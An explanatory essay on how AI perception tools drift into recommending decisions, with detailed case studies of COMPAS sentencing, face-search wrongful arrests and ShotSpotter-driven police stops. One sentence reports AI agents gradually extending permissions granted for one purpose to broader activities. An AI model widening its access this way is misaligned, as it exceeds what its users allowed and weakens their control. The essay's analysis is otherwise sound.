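# How AI Tools Built to Detect and Describe Come to Recommend Decisions

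## What does it mean for a perception tool to become a decision recommender?

A *perception tool* is an AI system whose output describes the world, such as a detection, a label, a similarity score, a transcript or an estimate. Some perception tools find faces in photographs, turn speech into text or pick out gunfire from street noise, and others estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. A *decision recommender* is a system whose output names, ranks or implies an action to take toward a person, a claim or a target. Perception tools often become decision recommenders after they go into service. Police forces have made arrests based on a face search, and the US military's Project Maven, which started as image analysis, came to suggest strike options.

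The *developer* makes the system, and the *deployer* is the police force, employer, insurer or military unit that uses it. The developer specifies and tests the system with a particular task, users, settings and consequences in mind, which together make up its *original scope*. *Scope drift* is a growing gap between the original scope and actual use, and it can happen even if the software doesn't change.

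An older name for this process is *function creep*, the gradual spread of a system from its original purpose to others, often without anyone making a new decision to allow it. In *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Koops (2021) observed that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase but nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. Koops defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...".

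In Koops's definition, "imperceptibly" means that the change is slow and hard to see, with each step small enough that nobody stops to decide anything. "Transformative" means that the steps add up to a change of kind, even though they look like a little more of the same. "Therewith contestable" means that people could reasonably object because this change of kind has happened without the debate it called for. "Proper activity" is a normative term that depends on somebody's view of what the system is for, so nobody can find function creep by reading the code alone. The definition doesn't make every instance of function creep wrong. For Koops, people use the term in an argument to make the change visible and to demand that it be discussed.

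### From detection to action

Suppose a railway company puts cameras above the platforms of a busy station to count passengers, so its planners know where crowding is worst. The same cameras could eventually supply data for six different outputs.

1. **Detect.** The software marks each person in the picture.
2. **Describe or score.** It measures how long each person has stood on the platform and attaches a "loitering score".
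3. **Predict.** It estimates the chance that a given passenger will steal from another in the next half hour.
4. **Rank or flag.** It draws a red outline around the passengers with the highest estimates and lists them on the guards' screen.
5. **Recommend.** A line of text appears: send an officer to platform 3.
6. **Act.** An officer stops the passenger and searches a bag, or the exit gate stays shut.

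Each step needs support that the previous one did not. A loitering score depends on someone's judgement that standing still is worth measuring. A prediction of theft is a claim about the future, which no camera can record. A recommendation adds the judgement that a stop is the right response, which an accurate head count does not support. The list subdivides an established scheme from automation research by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), which distinguished acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out.

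People argue most about ranking. A ranked list influences action, though a developer can call it mere sorting because a human still looks at every case. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* discusses a radiology tool that moves head scans with suspected bleeding to the front of the queue. The manufacturer describes it as workflow software that issues no diagnosis, and a radiologist still reads every scan in full. But the order of the queue affects when each patient gets care, and a patient whose bleed the software misses may wait longer.

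People can consistently distinguish perception tools from decision recommenders, at least when working from written descriptions. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* sorted 1,482 device listings by function, with image interpretation in one category and triage alerts, risk scores and predictions in another. Two coders working independently agreed on 96.3% of the listings. They relied on manufacturers' descriptions and each device's *intended purpose*, the use its developer states, to which many legal duties attach. Their agreement therefore shows that people can classify a device's stated use, but not how hospitals go on to use it. General definitions don't help much either. The standard definition of an AI system reproduced in *CIRCLE* (2026) lists predictions, recommendations and decisions as possible outputs, so a product can move from one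 to another and still meet the same definition.

### Three routes

The developer might add a feature that recommends what to do. In the railway example, the camera supplier could ship an update that adds a "suggested response" panel to the guards' screen. This route is the easiest to trace, because it involves a release and probably a contract.

Alternatively, the deployer puts the same output to a new use. Without updating the tool, the company gives the station police a login, and officers begin choosing whom to question by how long people have stood on the platform. Prescription-drug monitoring programmes in the United States changed in this way. They began as healthcare tools for prescribers, as *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* recounts, then gained links to pharmacy boards, and then state laws opened them to law enforcement. In many jurisdictions they now operate as criminal-investigation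 databases, though they hold the same kind of data as before. Legislators passed those laws openly, so creep is not always stealthy, but a series of public decisions can still lead to a use that none of them considered.

The remaining route is a change in how people use the tool, without a software update or a new policy. Managers tell the guards that a red outline means "worth a look", and some months later the guards are walking up to whoever has one. In the same way, people can start to treat the possible matches from a face search as identifications. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it, contributes to this change. This route is the hardest to spot from outside because the manual, the contract and the software stay the same.

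The routes can combine, and they also occur in newer kinds of software. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an "overextension of delegated authority" in AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), in which permissions that the user granted for one purpose gradually expand to cover broader activities. The agent's access expands here, rather than the use of an output as in the camera case.

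### What scope drift is not

Engineers already use the word "drift" for a different problem, a change in input data. The station's head count may get worse in winter, for example, because passengers in hoods and heavy coats don't resemble those in the pictures the developer trained the software on. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) describes the repair as an effort to bring a model back to its original specification, "not to extend it". Retraining on winter pictures fixes the count, but it doesn't stop guards from using the count to pick out suspects, and a dashboard that tracks counting accuracy wouldn't show that problem.

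A system's behaviour can also change while its role stays the same. Microsoft's chatbot Tay turned abusive within sixteen hours of release as it adapted to hostile users, but Microsoft had not changed its role.

New features don't necessarily give a tool a new purpose. If the railway company adds a night mode or lets planners export the counts to a spreadsheet, the cameras' purpose is still to measure crowding. But the boundary isn't always clear. *Data Repurposing through Compatibility* (2023), which deals with European data-protection law, treats a switch to predicting a different target as an easy case of repurposing, and argues that some changes to data or algorithms should also count, even when the task stays the same.

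Scope drift also differs from deliberate misuse. A guard who searches the footage for a former partner knows that this breaks the rules. In scope drift, people usually believe they are using the tool properly, and a manager may have encouraged them, so rules against abuse won't stop it.

A system can also change direction while its purpose stays the same, which the concept of function creep tends to miss. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, distinguishes this shift from a system's outward expansion. Welfare software may continue to assess claimants but be used less to help them and more to police them. At the station, managers who once responded to crowd counts by opening extra gates might later respond by turning people away, and both would count as crowd management. Because a system's original scope includes the consequences for which its developer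 tested it, this shift is also scope drift, even if the stated purpose hasn't changed.

### Was there ever an original purpose?

All of this assumes that a system has an original purpose to depart from. The researcher Arif Kornweitz disputes this in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, a guest essay for the AI Now Institute. Kornweitz argues that face recognition and similar systems "are built to be repurposed", and that the ability to add functions is one of their core features. Calling each new use "creep" treats routine operation as an accident and credits designers with control they never had. What counts as the system's purpose depends on whose interests and norms prevail.

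One of Kornweitz's examples is a problem for any definition that requires a change in what a system does. The World Food Programme, which keeps biometric records of people who receive food aid, announced a partnership with the data-analytics firm Palantir. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared retribution from the Assad government because the partnership suggested that they might be supplying data to American agencies. The programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data. The system's function had not changed, but the possibility of a new one put people in danger.

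Kornweitz is probably right about purpose. A company that hopes to sell one face-recognition engine to shops, employers and police forces has little reason to state a narrow one. Testing is harder to dismiss as a fiction, because whether anyone measured the system's errors on particular data for a particular task is a fact, and present use can be compared with it. That is a good reason to judge drift against the tested scope and give less weight to the marketing. Doing so would not have helped the Red Crescent workers, whose problem was what others might believe about the system.

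Expansion can also be beneficial. *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* reports a pilot survey whose respondents disagreed over whether clinicians should use a tool only as its designers intended. Some feared that a strict rule would stifle innovation, and noted that doctors already prescribe diabetes drugs for weight loss. Others replied that the intended use is the one most likely to have been evaluated. Even those who favoured flexibility accepted that it carried risk, and one suggested requiring ethical approval. Kornweitz also gives an example of beneficial repurposing, in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues took a system that assigned health-risk scores to patients and used it to expose a racial bias in the scores, which treated past spending on care as a measure of need.

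Acting on predictions isn't the problem in itself, either. Los Angeles County uses a predictive model to prevent homelessness. Its operators had it independently evaluated by experiment, and preliminary assessments, according to Dedyaev, showed a substantial reduction in homelessness. The county also arranged for the state to bear the consequences of wrong predictions. By contrast, Michigan's MiDAS system did great harm without drifting from its original purpose. It was built to detect fraud, and it falsely accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment-benefit fraud.

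### COMPAS: from treatment planning to sentencing

The risk score COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) shows how this change happens in practice. It uses criminal records and an interview to estimate risk, giving scores from one to ten that compare a person with groups of past offenders. *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Bradley, 2016) records that the company Northpointe designed it to help a corrections department place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment.

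Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012 and attached the scores to the presentence reports that judges read, which brought the scores into sentencing. The reports carried a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. Tim Brennan, who co-created COMPAS, later testified that he had not designed it for sentencing and had wanted "to stay away from the courts". He said he "gradually softened" because so many decisions are made there.

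Brennan gave that testimony in the appeal of Paul Zilly, whose case ProPublica reported in its 2016 investigation *Machine Bias*. Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and a few tools, and the defence had accepted a plea deal in which the prosecutor asked for one year in the county jail. After seeing the scores, the judge overturned the deal and imposed two years in state prison. He cut the sentence by six months after hearing Brennan, and said that without COMPAS he would probably have given eighteen months in the first place.

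Eric Loomis's challenge reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, and the trial judge cited the risk assessment as one reason for ruling out probation. The court upheld the sentence, accepting the judge's later statement that it would have been the same without the score. It also ruled that judges may weigh COMPAS when considering whether to divert low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision, and setting the conditions of probation. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor on whether supervision is safe. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence, and presentence reports that include a score must carry written warnings, including that Northpointe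 did not develop COMPAS for sentencing and that nobody had yet validated it on a Wisconsin population.

These terms are hard to reconcile, because a score that may keep a low-risk offender out of prison also affects who goes in. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the distinction in a concurrence, writing that courts may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, doubted that this would change much. All else being equal, he told ProPublica in a report carried by Urban Milwaukee as *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, a high score makes it much less likely that a person will avoid prison or get the minimum. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, from the vendor equivant, described the ruling more simply, announcing that the state could continue using COMPAS "to aid judges with sentencing decisions", so the tool's stated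 use now matched its actual use.

### The vocabulary of error

A *false positive* is a false alarm, such as a red outline around a passenger who steals nothing. A *false negative* is a miss, such as a thief who gets no outline. The *threshold* is the score above which the system reports a result or staff act on it. Lowering the threshold leads guards to catch more thieves but also to stop more honest people, and raising it reduces both numbers. The *base rate* is how common the thing being detected is among the cases examined. Hardly any passengers steal, so even quite good software will mostly outline people who have done nothing. *Positive predictive value* is the share of positive outputs that are correct, which is what a guard looking at a red outline most needs to know.

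ProPublica's study of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, gives figures for some of these measures. Of the people COMPAS marked as likely to re-offend, 61% were arrested again within two years. Of those it marked as likely to commit a violent crime, 20% went on to do so. Both figures are positive predictive values, and the second is lower probably in large part because violent crime is rarer. The false-positive rate is the share of people who did *not* re-offend who had been labeled higher-risk. It was 44.9% for black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

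Someone has to set the threshold, and that choice trades harm to one group against harm to another. Engel and co-authors, writing about COMPAS in 2024, argue that this trade-off between innocent defendants and future victims "should not be buried in the code", and that legislators and courts should make it themselves. At the railway station, the engineers set the threshold long ago, when the system was used to count people and a mistake harmed nobody.

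## How did face search become a basis for arrest?

A face search compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database of known people and returns those who look most similar. It is a perception tool because its output describes a resemblance. American police departments' policies generally treat the results as leads that officers must then check, but some officers have gone from a search result to an arrest with almost no further investigation.

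### From photograph to candidate list

The search begins with a *probe image*, a picture of the person police want to identify, often from a security camera. The software finds the face and converts its features into a *template*, a numerical code for that face. It then compares the template with the stored template of every face in the database, which usually holds mugshots, driving-licence photographs or both. Each comparison produces a *similarity score*, and the software returns the highest-scoring faces as a *candidate list*, which can have one entry or hundreds.

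Similarity scores are easy to misread. Some systems give them as percentages and others on a scale such as zero to 1,000, but both measure how close two templates are. A 93% score doesn't mean a 93% chance that the candidate is the suspect, as the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) points out in the American Civil Liberties Union's lawsuit on behalf of a Florida man named Robert Dillon. That chance also depends on whether the culprit is in the database and how many other people look like him, which comparing two faces can't show.

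Face search depends heavily on the quality of the probe image. Database photographs usually show a face from the front in good light, while a security camera may catch it from above, in shadow, or half turned away. The user manual for the St Louis police mugshot system calls for a high-quality image, but The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) recounts that detectives there searched with a still of a man in a hood and a surgical mask. The software still returned several names, including that of Christopher Gatlin, whose public defender, Brooke Lima, described the system as "a search engine that is determined to give you a result". Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release, before prosecutors dropped the case.

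### What the government's tests measure

Lima's description fits one of two ways to set up a face search, and official accuracy figures mean different things in each. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs the main public tests. For its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), NIST tested 203 prototype algorithms, nearly all from commercial developers, on a collection built mainly from 26.6 million mugshot-style portraits.

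In *investigation* mode the software returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, however weak the resemblance, and a human reviews them after every search. NIST's example is a search with a crime-scene photograph. In *identification* mode the operator sets a threshold, usually a high one, and the software returns only the faces that score above it. A licensing office might use this mode to check whether an applicant already holds a licence under another name. Most of those searches should return no faces, and a human has to look only when the software returns a candidate.

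NIST reports two error rates. The *false negative identification rate*, or miss rate, is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to return them. The *false positive identification rate* is the share of searches for people not in the database that return somebody. In investigation mode, a search has no threshold and returns a full list for anyone, so the second rate is always 100%, even for a perfect algorithm. The miss rate is therefore the only informative figure for the mode detectives use, but it doesn't measure what a detective with a name needs to know, which is how often the name is wrong.

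The miss rates are very low. Among algorithms that developers submitted in 2018, the best two left the right person out of the top 50 in fewer than 0.1% of searches of a database of 12 million people. The best algorithm failed to rank the right person first in only 0.12% of searches, after NIST excluded mislabeled files, side views and pictures with no face. Error rates had fallen about a hundredfold since 2010, and today's algorithms are very likely better still. But NIST cautioned that many algorithms did much worse than the leaders, and that only the most accurate worked well on poor images. It also cautioned that in at least 5% of images, the right person could rank first with a score too weak to distinguish a true match from a false one, so a human had to decide.

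Identification mode yields a meaningful false positive rate, but only for a particular threshold, database size and kind of photograph, so the rate doesn't apply to a department that searches without a threshold. Neither rate shows how often police search for someone who isn't in the database, because NIST's staff choose the proportion of such searches when they design the test.

The tests also don't cover the human review that leads to an arrest. NIST left the accuracy of human examiners in forensic work out of scope, though it noted that reviewers make recognition errors and need good images. According to the ACLU, even professional face examiners were wrong about 30% of the time on average on simulated versions of the task. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told The Washington Post that nobody had independently tested the whole procedure as police typically carry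 it out, with low-quality stills and an officer picking one face from a list.

### Why big databases produce lookalikes

Suppose that an algorithm, at some threshold, wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. A search compares one face with every face in the database, so the chance of a false match grows with the size of the database. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a search is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the chance of a false match in one comparison and *N* is the number of faces in the database. The table gives the result for four database sizes. St Louis's mugshot system is slightly larger than the database in the second row, and the last row uses the 2022 size of FACES, which the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida runs for at least 196 agencies.

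| Faces in the database | Chance of at least one false match | Average number of false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 1% | 0.01 |
| 250,000 | about 22% | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | about 63% | 1 |
| 38,500,000 | practically 100% | 38.5 |

The assumption of independence is not strictly true. Databases contain siblings and several pictures of the same person, so a search that produces one false match is more likely to produce others. For a given average number of false matches, this clustering makes the chance of at least one somewhat lower than in the table. A blurred probe raises that chance if it resembles many faces, because the false match rate is then higher than one in a million. Neither effect changes the general pattern.

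An operator can compensate for a large database by setting a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of a false match at 1% in a search of a million faces, the false match rate per comparison has to fall to about one in 100 million. But a stricter threshold also misses more true matches, mostly in the poor images that police often have. This is presumably why investigators prefer a list with no threshold and a human to sort through it.

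If a search returns 50 different people, at least 49 of them are the wrong person, and all 50 are if the culprit isn't in the database. The software picked them from perhaps millions of people because they look like the culprit. A larger database gives it a better chance of finding somebody whom even a careful person would confuse with the culprit. NIST also warns that the algorithms are not built to rule people out, since a low score can come from two different faces or from a bad picture of the same face.

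### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, was arrested after a face search. He is suing the city of Jacksonville Beach, the police officer who investigated him, and the sheriff and a sergeant of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. The following account comes from the allegations in his amended complaint of July 2026, which the defendants may dispute.

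In November 2023 a man in a Jacksonville Beach McDonald's repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. In the pictures the man's face was small, partly in shadow and turned to one side. The investigating officer sent pictures to nearby agencies, and the sergeant in Jacksonville ran them through a face search. According to the investigating officer's notes, the sergeant reported "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

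Dillon alleges that the sergeant didn't pass on any warning that the match was only a lead, or mention how many other candidates the search had returned or what they had scored. The officer called Dillon the same day. Dillon told him that he lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, had never visited Jacksonville Beach, and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The officer replied that he was convinced Dillon was the suspect.

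The police department already had a 2022 policy on face search. It classed results as "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination" and not solely on the search. But it contained nothing about how to make that determination, what evidence would count as corroboration, or how good a probe image had to be. The ACLU argues that an officer could reasonably conclude from it that showing the candidate's photograph to a witness was enough.

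In January 2024, more than two months after the incident, another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager. She had been busy that night and had not heard everything the man said to the girl, but she remembered him as a regular customer. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100%" sure. Police never showed the girl any photographs.

The investigation then went quiet for six months. In July the officer applied for an arrest warrant, citing the 93% match and the manager's choice. Dillon alleges that the application left out most of what pointed away from him:

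- The manager had called the suspect a regular, while Dillon lived a day's round trip away.
- Number-plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles anywhere in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.
- Dillon had denied everything on the telephone and described his scar.
- The probe image was poor, and the department's own policy treated search results as leads.

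A judge weighing the application would have wanted to know the result of the number-plate search, which the officer had requested himself. The result didn't prove innocence, since a car can go unrecorded or a person can travel in someone else's. The officer could also have asked McDonald's for its mobile-order records, because the suspect seemed to have ordered by phone, or checked older footage for a regular customer's earlier visits, but Dillon alleges that he did neither.

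A judge signed the warrant on August 1, 2024. Later that month, a deputy arrested Dillon at home in front of his wife, and Dillon spent the night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges in October.

If the account is accurate, people treated the search result as more certain each time they passed it on, without any new information about the face to justify it. The search found a resemblance between a man in Fort Myers and a bad photograph. The sergeant called it a match, the officer treated the match as an identification, and the identification became part of the case for *probable cause*, the reasonable grounds that American police need for an arrest.

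### Why the witness did not confirm the match

The manager's choice looks like the strongest evidence against Dillon. She had seen the suspect several times and was sure. An officer might well think that the computer and the manager had independently identified the same man.

The face search and the witness's identification were not independent, because both depended on facial resemblance. The software searched for the face most like the culprit's, and then the police asked someone who remembered the culprit to choose the face most like his. An innocent person who passes the first test is therefore likely to pass the second. The other faces in the photo array make this worse. Police choose these "fillers", who are known to be innocent, because they resemble the person under suspicion. If that person is only a lookalike, the fillers have been matched to him and probably resemble the culprit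 less than he does.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a witness picks the culprit out of an array 60% of the time, and picks an innocent suspect who only vaguely resembles the culprit 10% of the time. A pick is then six times as likely if the suspect is guilty, which makes it useful evidence. Now suppose the innocent suspect is a close lookalike and the witness picks him 50% of the time. A pick is then only 1.2 times as likely if the suspect is guilty, so it is very weak evidence. A good memory is little protection, because remembering the culprit's face accurately is what leads the witness to pick the lookalike.

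Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies eyewitness error, told The Washington Post that police who put such a person in a lineup may in effect "trick" the witness, knowingly or not. "Of course they're going to pick him," he said. The same concern was raised in a federal court in Michigan in December 2024, in the case of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested the year before. In a friend-of-the-court brief, the ACLU (2024) argued that a witness identification based solely on a face search result is "inherently suggestive". By its count, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo array in more than half of the known wrongful arrests.

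Some lineups also go wrong for reasons that predate face search. In Gatlin's case, the witness was the victim, a security guard with a brain injury who told officers that he remembered very little. He first put Gatlin's photograph in the discard pile and pointed to another man. A detective kept prompting him, at one point suggesting that he imagine the men in a stocking cap, until the guard chose Gatlin. A judge who later watched the recording barred the identification from court. But better conduct by the detective would not have fixed the array, because a witness who is shown a lookalike has a good chance of choosing the wrong person even when the officer is neutral.

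Expert review has a similar weakness when the expert compares the same two faces. A trained examiner for the state of Michigan went through hundreds of photographs from a search and chose Robert Williams. She later explained that she "loved" his facial hair growth pattern and the thickness of his lips. Detroit police arrested Williams, who was innocent, partly because of her finding.

Corroboration has to come from evidence that would be different if the lookalike were innocent, such as phone location, payment records or fingerprints. Police also have to take that evidence into account when it suggests the match is wrong. In Woodbridge, New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks after a face search even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene clearly pointed to another potential suspect.

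### How common are these arrests?

The best available evidence on ordinary practice is a Washington Post investigation published in January 2025. Its reporters identified 75 police departments that use face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. The records from 17 of the 40 lacked enough detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the result. Of the other 23 departments, 15, in 12 states, had arrested people identified by the software with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules. One police report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

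Fifteen of the 23 departments, or 65%, made at least one arrest on a face match alone, but the share of arrests that lacked other evidence could be very different. The 23 are also not a random sample, since they kept detailed records and handed them over. More secretive departments may be better or worse. The sample is also very small compared with the 3,100 departments that Clearview AI, which sells face search software, told potential investors use its tools. Still, the investigation shows that arrests on a face match alone were not confined to one or two careless departments.

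The reporters found eight wrongful arrests. By July 2026 the ACLU had counted 15, and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* also put the number at over a dozen. The cases the ACLU names don't include Alain Vizcay Osorio's in Kentucky, so the total is probably at least 16. The count has risen partly because some arrests became public years after they happened. Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma resident, was arrested at the request of Maryland police in June 2021, but her arrest became public only in April 2026.

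Two of the recent cases involved long detentions far from home. Ratanpal (2026), in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, reported that Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent six months in jail after software linked her to a series of bank frauds in Fargo, North Dakota. She says she is innocent and is suing the city and a detective. Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, became a suspect in a car theft after a search by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which had also run Dillon's photograph. According to the complaint in Dillon's case, Richardson spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped all charges in May 2026. Both cases fit a pattern that a large database would produce, because a search over a wide area can return someone with no connection to the place where the crime happened. That distance ought to raise doubts, but an officer who takes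 the match as settled may disregard it.

Seven of the eight people in The Washington Post's count are black. Federal tests in 2019 found that some software misidentified black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as it did white men. Eight cases are too few to show how much of the imbalance comes from the software and how much from who is in mugshot databases or whom police search for. Dillon's case suggests that anyone can be misidentified if the photograph is bad enough.

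The eighth person, Jason Vernau, was arrested after the software identified him correctly. Miami police had run a face search on a picture from a bank's security camera, but the bank had sent them the wrong clip. Vernau was a customer who had cashed a legitimate $1,500 cheque on the same day that someone else cashed a fraudulent one for $36,000. He spent three days in jail. More accurate software would not have prevented the arrest, because a face search can identify the person in a picture but cannot show whether that person committed the crime.

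### Is the software at fault, or the police?

Those who run and sell these systems say that the software worked properly and officers broke the rules. After Dillon sued, the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which operates FACES, said that "Facial recognition results are never 'matches'" and that the Jacksonville Beach officer had been wrong to find probable cause solely from a photograph in the results. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics*, an article in the trade press, makes the same argument more generally. On this view, the software is, if anything, too good at finding people who look very much like the suspect, and police failed to do ordinary work such as checking an alibi.

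Much of this argument is right. Officers could have cleared most of the people in the known cases with basic checks, and the software did not make them ignore scars or fingerprints. Face recognition also helped federal investigators identify people who attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. That inquiry has produced more than 1,200 convictions, though not all of them can be credited to the software. Investigators gathered a great deal of other evidence, including phone location data and social media posts, so the face search served as a lead, as the policies intend.

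The argument is weaker, though, as a defence of the whole arrangement. The misleading phrase in Dillon's case, "93% match", allegedly came from the sergeant who handled the search, before the investigating officer had done anything with the result. The policy that the officer is supposed to have broken gave him no standard to meet. Of 23 departments with usable records, 15 have made arrests of a kind that most of their policies forbid, so the policies are a poor description of what the tool is for. A developer or operator who keeps supplying results to such departments can't treat this use as unexpected.

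Agencies also tend to pass responsibility to one another. The Pinellas office blamed the Jacksonville Beach officer. The Jacksonville Beach police replied that every warrant request goes to the State Attorney's Office and that whether to proceed is "solely their decision". T.K. Waters, the sheriff of Jacksonville, said he would probably throw an officer out of his office for offering a face recognition hit as probable cause, yet his own office's search led to Richardson's arrest. Experiments have found automation bias in many settings, and it is more dangerous when each agency expects another to do the checking.

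Nobody knows how many face searches police have run or how many correct arrests have followed. Most departments don't have to report their use of the technology, few keep good records, and only seven states have laws that explicitly require police or prosecutors to disclose it. The number of known wrongful arrests is a minimum for the same reason. An innocent person who pleads guilty to get out of jail, or who never learns that a face search supplied their name, won't appear in any count. Without both totals, nobody can calculate what share of these arrests are mistakes. The 15 or 16 known cases could be rare exceptions among many thousands of correct arrests, or mistakes could be common and mostly undiscovered.

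### What the Kentucky ruling decided

The Washington Post's investigation included the police department in Florence, Kentucky, where records showed that officers arrested four people after face searches without independent corroboration. One of the four pleaded guilty to theft, and the other cases were still pending. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, defended the practice, saying that officers must be free "to use common sense and available methods". A lawsuit against a Florence detective has now tested a similar position.

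Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution, alleging that Kilmer had relied solely on face recognition although department policy allowed it only as a source of leads. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to Reuters, as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

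Meredith also declined to give Kilmer *qualified immunity* at this stage. That doctrine protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established, and Kilmer had argued that Osorio had not shown such a violation. The judge gave weight to what the warrant application left out, and saw "good reason" to believe that the detective would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he arrived at Osorio's name.

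The ruling is important, but it comes early in the case. When a court decides whether to dismiss a suit, it generally takes the plaintiff's version of the facts as true, so Meredith has not found that Kilmer did what Osorio alleges. Kilmer can contest the facts, and can probably raise immunity again once there is evidence. One federal trial judge's decision also doesn't bind other judges, though lawyers in similar suits will cite it.

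The judge described the match as a conclusion about guilt, but a face search only shows that two pictures look alike, and the detective has to infer the rest. The description does fit how Kilmer allegedly used the output, with a perception tool serving to recommend a decision.

The word "uncorroborated" leaves a larger gap. An officer who arrests on a face match alone now has reason to worry, at least in that court. But the officer in Dillon's case also had a confident witness, and he could call that corroboration. A court could reject that answer only if it accepted the argument about lookalikes. Detroit, which paid Robert Williams $300,000 in a settlement, and Indiana already forbid arrests based only on a face search followed by a photo lineup, according to the ACLU. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

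## How have gunshot sensors and number-plate readers come to guide police stops?

A face search at least points to a particular person. A gunshot sensor estimates that someone fired a gun at a certain place and time, and a number-plate reader produces a string of letters and digits. Police use both to help decide whom to stop, though neither shows who fired the gun or what the driver has done.

The best-known gunshot system is ShotSpotter. Its maker, now called SoundThinking, says in its *ShotSpotter Frequently Asked Questions* that more than 180 cities use the system.

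### How microphones locate a gunshot

ShotSpotter uses microphones mounted high up around a neighbourhood. Such systems typically need 15 to 20 sensors per square mile, according to *Police Technology*, from the Illinois state research body ICJIA. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so a bang reaches the nearest sensor first. The system doesn't know when the gun went off, so it uses the differences between arrival times. If sensor A picks up the bang half a second before sensor B, the gun was about 170 metres closer to A. The places that fit this difference form a curve on a map. A third sensor adds a second curve, and the gun was where the two cross. IEEE's *Gunshot detection systems* gives three sensors, not all in a line, as the minimum for finding a position on a flat map, and a fourth improves accuracy.

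Small timing errors can put a gunshot in the wrong location. New York's contract requires ShotSpotter to locate a shot to within 25 metres, a distance that sound covers in about seven hundredths of a second. An echo from a tall building can easily arrive that much later than the direct sound.

The system also has to distinguish gunfire from fireworks and other bangs. Software makes a first classification, then an employee at SoundThinking's review centre listens to a clip and decides whether to alert the police, all in under a minute. An Associated Press report carried by NCJA, a criminal justice association, described the reviewers' confidential guide. Reviewers judge the rhythm of the bangs, check whether the picture of the sound wave looks like "a sideways Christmas tree", and ask themselves if they are completely certain. SoundThinking says human review makes the system more accurate.

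### From sending officers to stopping people

ShotSpotter's basic use is to send officers to a place, which requires only a reasonable chance that someone has just fired a gun there. Chicago gave alerts the same priority as a gun crime in progress and told officers to look for victims, evidence and anyone who might be involved. The last instruction makes an estimate about a place a reason to examine people as well.

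The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 alerts that police responded to between January 1, 2020 and May 31, 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1% of all alerts and 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome.

The inspectors could link 1,056 alerts, or 2.1%, to at least one documented stop. Officers stopped 1,740 people in those incidents. They patted someone down after 825 of the 1,056 alerts and recovered a gun after 152, or about 14%. Even if every one of those alerts was real gunfire, in most of the incidents officers found no gun on or near the people they stopped. Some shooters may have thrown the gun away, so this doesn't prove that everyone stopped in those incidents was innocent. But even a correct alert was weak evidence about whoever happened to be nearby.

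The true number of stops is probably higher. Another 1,366 stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter but didn't include the number of any recorded alert. The inspectors read 72 of these and found that 13 concerned a specific alert that officers had filed under a different number. In ten others, officers weren't responding to an alert but cited the general frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for the stop or for what they did during it.

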